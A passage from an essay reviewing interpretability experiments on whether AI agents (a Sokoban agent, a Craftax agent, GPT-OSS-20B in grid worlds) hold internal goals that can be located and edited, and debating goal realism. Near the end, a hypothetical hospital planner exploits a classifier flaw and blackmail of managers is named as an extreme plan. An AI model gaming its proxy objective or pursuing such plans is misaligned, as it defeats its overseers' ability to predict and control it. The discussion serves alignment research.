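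Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares, offers more ways to reach a goal. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make a level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined an agent that learned to play Sokoban without a built-in model of how the game works.

The experimenters trained linear classifiers on the agent's internal state to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions for all the squares form a map of the agent's plan. As the agent computes, routes on the map grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaces a short route that turns out to be impossible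 with a longer one. It also adapts its plans in levels where walls appear or disappear. When the experimenters made the agent wait for five steps before it moved, its plans became more accurate.

Bush and colleagues then edited the plans. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. At every step, they added a vector meaning "never" to squares on the short route. They also added a vector for the direction of the long route at its start, until the agent had passed that point. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. In 200 levels the routes were for the agent to walk, and in another 200 they were for pushing a box. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

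| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Random vectors | Agent pushes the box the long way | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These are high success rates, but the edits changed only how the agent pursued its goal. The agent still put the boxes on the targets. Bush and colleagues did not attempt to edit the goal itself, which would have made the agent try to do something else with the boxes, such as collect them in a corner.

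The experiment resembles the blocked-route test, carried out inside the agent's network. The "never" vectors closed the usual route in the plan, and the agent completed a different one. The other vector directed it to the start of the detour, but it had to plan the rest itself. The Sokoban agent thus does much of what the engine in Carlsmith's picture is supposed to do, but nobody has shown how to change its goal. There is stronger evidence that the maze network's target can be changed than that the network plans.

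### Reflexes and long-horizon reasoning

*Searching for Goals*, a blog post inspired by Wentworth's proposal, describes an attempt to find a swappable goal in an agent with many possible goals. The agent plays Craftax, a simplified Minecraft-style game where a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. It is a transformer with about five million parameters, trained for a billion steps.

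The first approach was to look for goals in the agent's activations. Linear classifiers could predict what the agent would pursue next, but so could classifiers that had only the agent's observations and inventory. An agent carrying the materials for a torch will probably make one, and predicting this doesn't require knowing its internal state. Adding the classifiers' vectors to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

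The second approach changed the agent's weights. The experimenter trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, then copied the weights that had changed most back into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the five million weights was enough for the original agent to match the retrained copy on the new reward. But the important weights seemed to be tied to particular goals, and the experimenter did not find a common set that worked for all goals. The post concludes that the agent has partly retargetable "goal-conditioned reflexes" but no retargetable long-horizon reasoning. Strengthening the habits that lead to killing cows produces an agent that kills cows without planning how to find them.

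By this distinction, the function vector experiments so far show something like a reflex. The vector supplies a condition, such as "opposite" or "capital", and the network responds at once with a procedure it already has. In one way this is closer to a slot than anything in the Craftax agent, because different vectors can be inserted at the same place in the network without changing its weights. But no function vector experiment has shown a process that takes the vector's content as a goal and reasons over many steps about how to reach it. The step-by-step vectors for car advertisements, and the chains in which each comma needs its own vector, suggest a series of reflexes.

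The post also gives a reason not to generalise from Craftax to language models. An agent trained on a few rewards may have learned only a few goals, whereas a model trained on a vast amount of text may have learned to represent almost any goal an engineer could want.

### Language-model agents in a grid

Language-model agents can find the means to a goal stated in words. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) told GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square in a grid drawn with text characters. In some grids a locked door blocked the way, and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in all 100 attempts. When the grid had a key but no door, the model picked up the key in only 17% of attempts.

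An agent that wanted the key only as a means to the goal would behave roughly this way. However, the 17% doesn't quite fit a pure planner, and when the model made a wrong move in these grids, it moved towards the useless key 75% of the time. In another set of grids with two equally short routes, it collected a useless key in 67.3% of attempts. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress, as in many games, and doesn't always suppress the association. The model seems to be partly pursuing the stated goal and partly following habits.

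They then trained a small neural network on the model's activations. It identified about 70% of the squares in a grid correctly and usually placed the goal close to its true position. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal according to the decoded map. To test whether this information controls the moves, the researchers used pairs of grids that differed in the position of either the agent or the goal. They kept only pairs where the model moved correctly in both grids and no single move was correct in both. They then copied activations from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other.

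Copying at a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, which covered three layers and four sites: the whole grid, the squares that differed, the end of the prompt and the end of the model's reasoning. Copying at every layer at once, either at the tokens that describe the grid or at the token just before the answer, changed the move every time. In 144 control runs, where both grids required the same move, copying never changed it.

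The success from replacing the states at all layers does not show that the model stores its target in a form that an engineer could edit separately. Replacing every layer's state at the grid tokens is nearly the same as showing the model the other grid. Replacing every layer's state just before the answer probably copies a finished decision, as Variengien and Winsor's late patches copied the word "Valencia".

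Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied the same model in a grid with a key and a door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points, made it answer immediately, and recorded the probability of each move. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. Activations near each interruption also indicated how settled the choice was. A decoder's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.771 with the real values, compared with 0.644 for a baseline that used the length of the reasoning.

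Changing the choice through those activations was much harder. Adding a vector associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random vector of equal size. Replacing a small part of the state with the matching part from another decision never produced the intended move. Replacing the whole state at up to 12 tokens produced it in 20.8% of cases at the best layer.

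Changing the written reasoning worked far better. When Okcu and colleagues paired one grid with the reasoning from a different decision, the model gave the move that fitted the reasoning a probability of about 0.6 to 0.67, and the move that fitted the grid only 0.13 to 0.17. Adding a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct switched the answer every time when the model was still fairly undecided, and in 62.5% of cases even when the model gave its eventual move a probability of at least 0.95.

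They also looked for a standard the model might use to compare moves. They used the model's activations to assign each grid state a value, choosing the values that best explained why the model moved to one neighbouring state and not another. On states left out of the fitting, these values predicted 29.2% of the model's moves without reasoning and 45.2% after reasoning. Random guessing among four moves would get 25%. The fit after reasoning is better than chance but poor for an agent that usually moves sensibly. The model may not compare states in this way, or a simple formula applied to the next state may not capture how it does so.

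### Why failed edits are weak evidence

GPT-OSS-20B may represent a goal even though the edits failed. Suppose a network stores five copies of its target, each set to +1 for the red door or −1 for the blue one, and goes to whichever door the sum favours. If all five copies start at +1, an edit that flips one of them leaves the sum at +3, and the network still goes to the red door.

| Copies changed to −1 | Sum | Door |
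|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | Red |
| 1 | 3 | Red |
| 2 | 1 | Red |
| 3 | −1 | Blue |
| 5 | −5 | Blue |

If a network held five copies of its target, a decoder could read the target perfectly from any one of them, but editing one copy would never change the outcome, and editing all five always would. Arghal and colleagues found this pattern across layers. In the maze network, editing 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the real cheese worked better still, which shows that such redundancy occurs in practice.

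The reasoning text may be another copy. By the time the experimenters edit the activations at the last 12 tokens, the model may have written hundreds of words about which way to go. Its attention heads can still draw on those words, which would weaken the effect of the edit. The strong effect of changing the text supports this explanation.

Okcu and colleagues' decoder measured how settled the model's choice of move was, but their edits were meant to change which move it chose. The decoder was also nonlinear, while the steering edit added a single fixed direction. They say their results show only that these edits don't reliably control the move, not that the model doesn't use the information.

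Even a successful edit would have left the objective in doubt, as in the maze. The instruction to reach the goal square was the same in every grid, and Arghal and colleagues' pairs differed only in the position of the agent or the goal. To change the objective, an experimenter would have to replace "reach the goal" with something like "reach the key and stay there".

The failures still count against the version of the slot hypothesis in which the current target is stored in a single vector at one of the tested layers and sites. Copying that vector should then have changed the move. In a comparable test, task vectors usually overrode a prompt full of examples of another task. But Hendel and colleagues chose the best layer from a wide search, and their model answered immediately instead of reasoning first. A fair comparison would search all the layers of GPT-OSS-20B and make the edit before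 the model starts to reason.

Suppose such a search found a vector that sent the model to the key, even around a new obstacle. The vector would then hold an end that the system pursues, but it could still be an instruction. "Navigate to G" is an instruction, and it also makes the model fetch a key when it needs one. The blocked-route test can show whether a vector describes an end or a series of moves, but not whether the end is the model's own or one it pursues because it is following instructions. In the second case, following instructions would be the outermost call, in Wentworth's terms.

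### When an explicit objective does not govern

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope doubt that finding an inner objective would settle much. They describe a hospital planner that uses a classifier to choose the language model's plan least likely to lead to a lawsuit. The planner has an explicit objective, but they argue that this objective works less like the system's true goal than like evidence that shifts the language model's existing tendencies.

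Some invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose that one in a thousand of the language model's plans is to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, and that the classifier gives this plan the lowest score. The planner picks it whenever it appears among the N proposals, which has the probability

1 − 0.999^N

With 10 proposals, the probability is about 1%, and the planner nearly always chooses the safest-looking of ten ordinary operations, so its choice depends heavily on what the language model tends to propose. With 1,000 proposals the probability is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. A stronger search therefore leads the planner to exploit a classifier mistake, and never to a cunning strategy for avoiding lawsuits. Belrose and Pope add that there is no reason to expect the classifier, which learned from past medical plans, to give its most extreme scores to plans such as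 blackmailing the hospital's managers.

The example shows that an objective can be mislabelled, but not that the objective plays no part in the planner's behaviour. "Choose the plan with the lowest score" describes exactly what the planner does. If the hospital closed the operating room, the planner would choose the lowest-scoring plan that remained, so it would change its means when circumstances changed, as a system with an objective should. The wrong label is still a serious safety problem, because an engineer who found the classifier and trusted its name would predict the wrong behaviour.

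The hospital planner is also unusually crude, since the scores have no influence on what the language model proposes. The Sokoban agent, by contrast, appears to revise a route that proves impossible, so its evaluation of one plan helps to shape the next. Belrose and Pope anticipate this objection in a footnote. They accept that a real inner optimiser would not rely on a single round of random sampling, but argue that it would still use internal scores to favour some computations over others, and that any biases in how it did so would separate its behaviour further from the scores. Feedback could have that effect, but it could equally bring the behaviour closer to high-scoring plans, because the system no longer depends on chance to find them. Which effect is larger will depend on the system.

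Wentworth gave the most useful comment on the post. He accepted that an internal symbol for a goal need not correspond neatly to anything in the world, although he expected training to push such symbols towards real structures. He thought the overall case against goal realism was probably mostly true of language models and false of humans, but that the post's arguments gave little direct evidence about either. He also rejected the step from reductionism in general to reducing goals to behaviour, since one could equally reduce a goal to a mechanism inside the system.

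Carlsmith's reply to the post supports the half about humans. A person buys a plane ticket to New York because she wants to go there and explicitly understands how the ticket will help. If the airline cancels the flight, she will probably look for a train. Her goal explains both choices, while a list of her habits would explain the second less well. One of the post's two authors later wrote that they had not meant to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals.

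In early 2024, Wentworth doubted, with low confidence, that the architectures of the time favoured a general-purpose search inside the network. He noted that a language model can imitate the search of a person thinking aloud, though he thought this did not work very well. Developers have since trained models specifically to reason this way. The grid experiments fit his description. GPT-OSS-20B gets the key when it needs it, and its written reasoning influences its moves far more than the activations Okcu and colleagues edited. If a model of this kind has an objective that guides its choice of means, much of that objective may be in the prompt and the reasoning text, and a function vector taken from one token would miss that part.

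Belrose and Pope's own account of goals is compatible with the blocked-route test. In another footnote, they argue that an agent's goal can't change without some change in what it would do in some possible situation. If they are right, a vector that changed a model's goal would also change its behaviour in some situation, and a closed corridor is a good one to test. A reductionist could regard the detour as one more pattern of behaviour, while a realist would cite the goal as its cause, but both would still need to know whether the model takes the detour.
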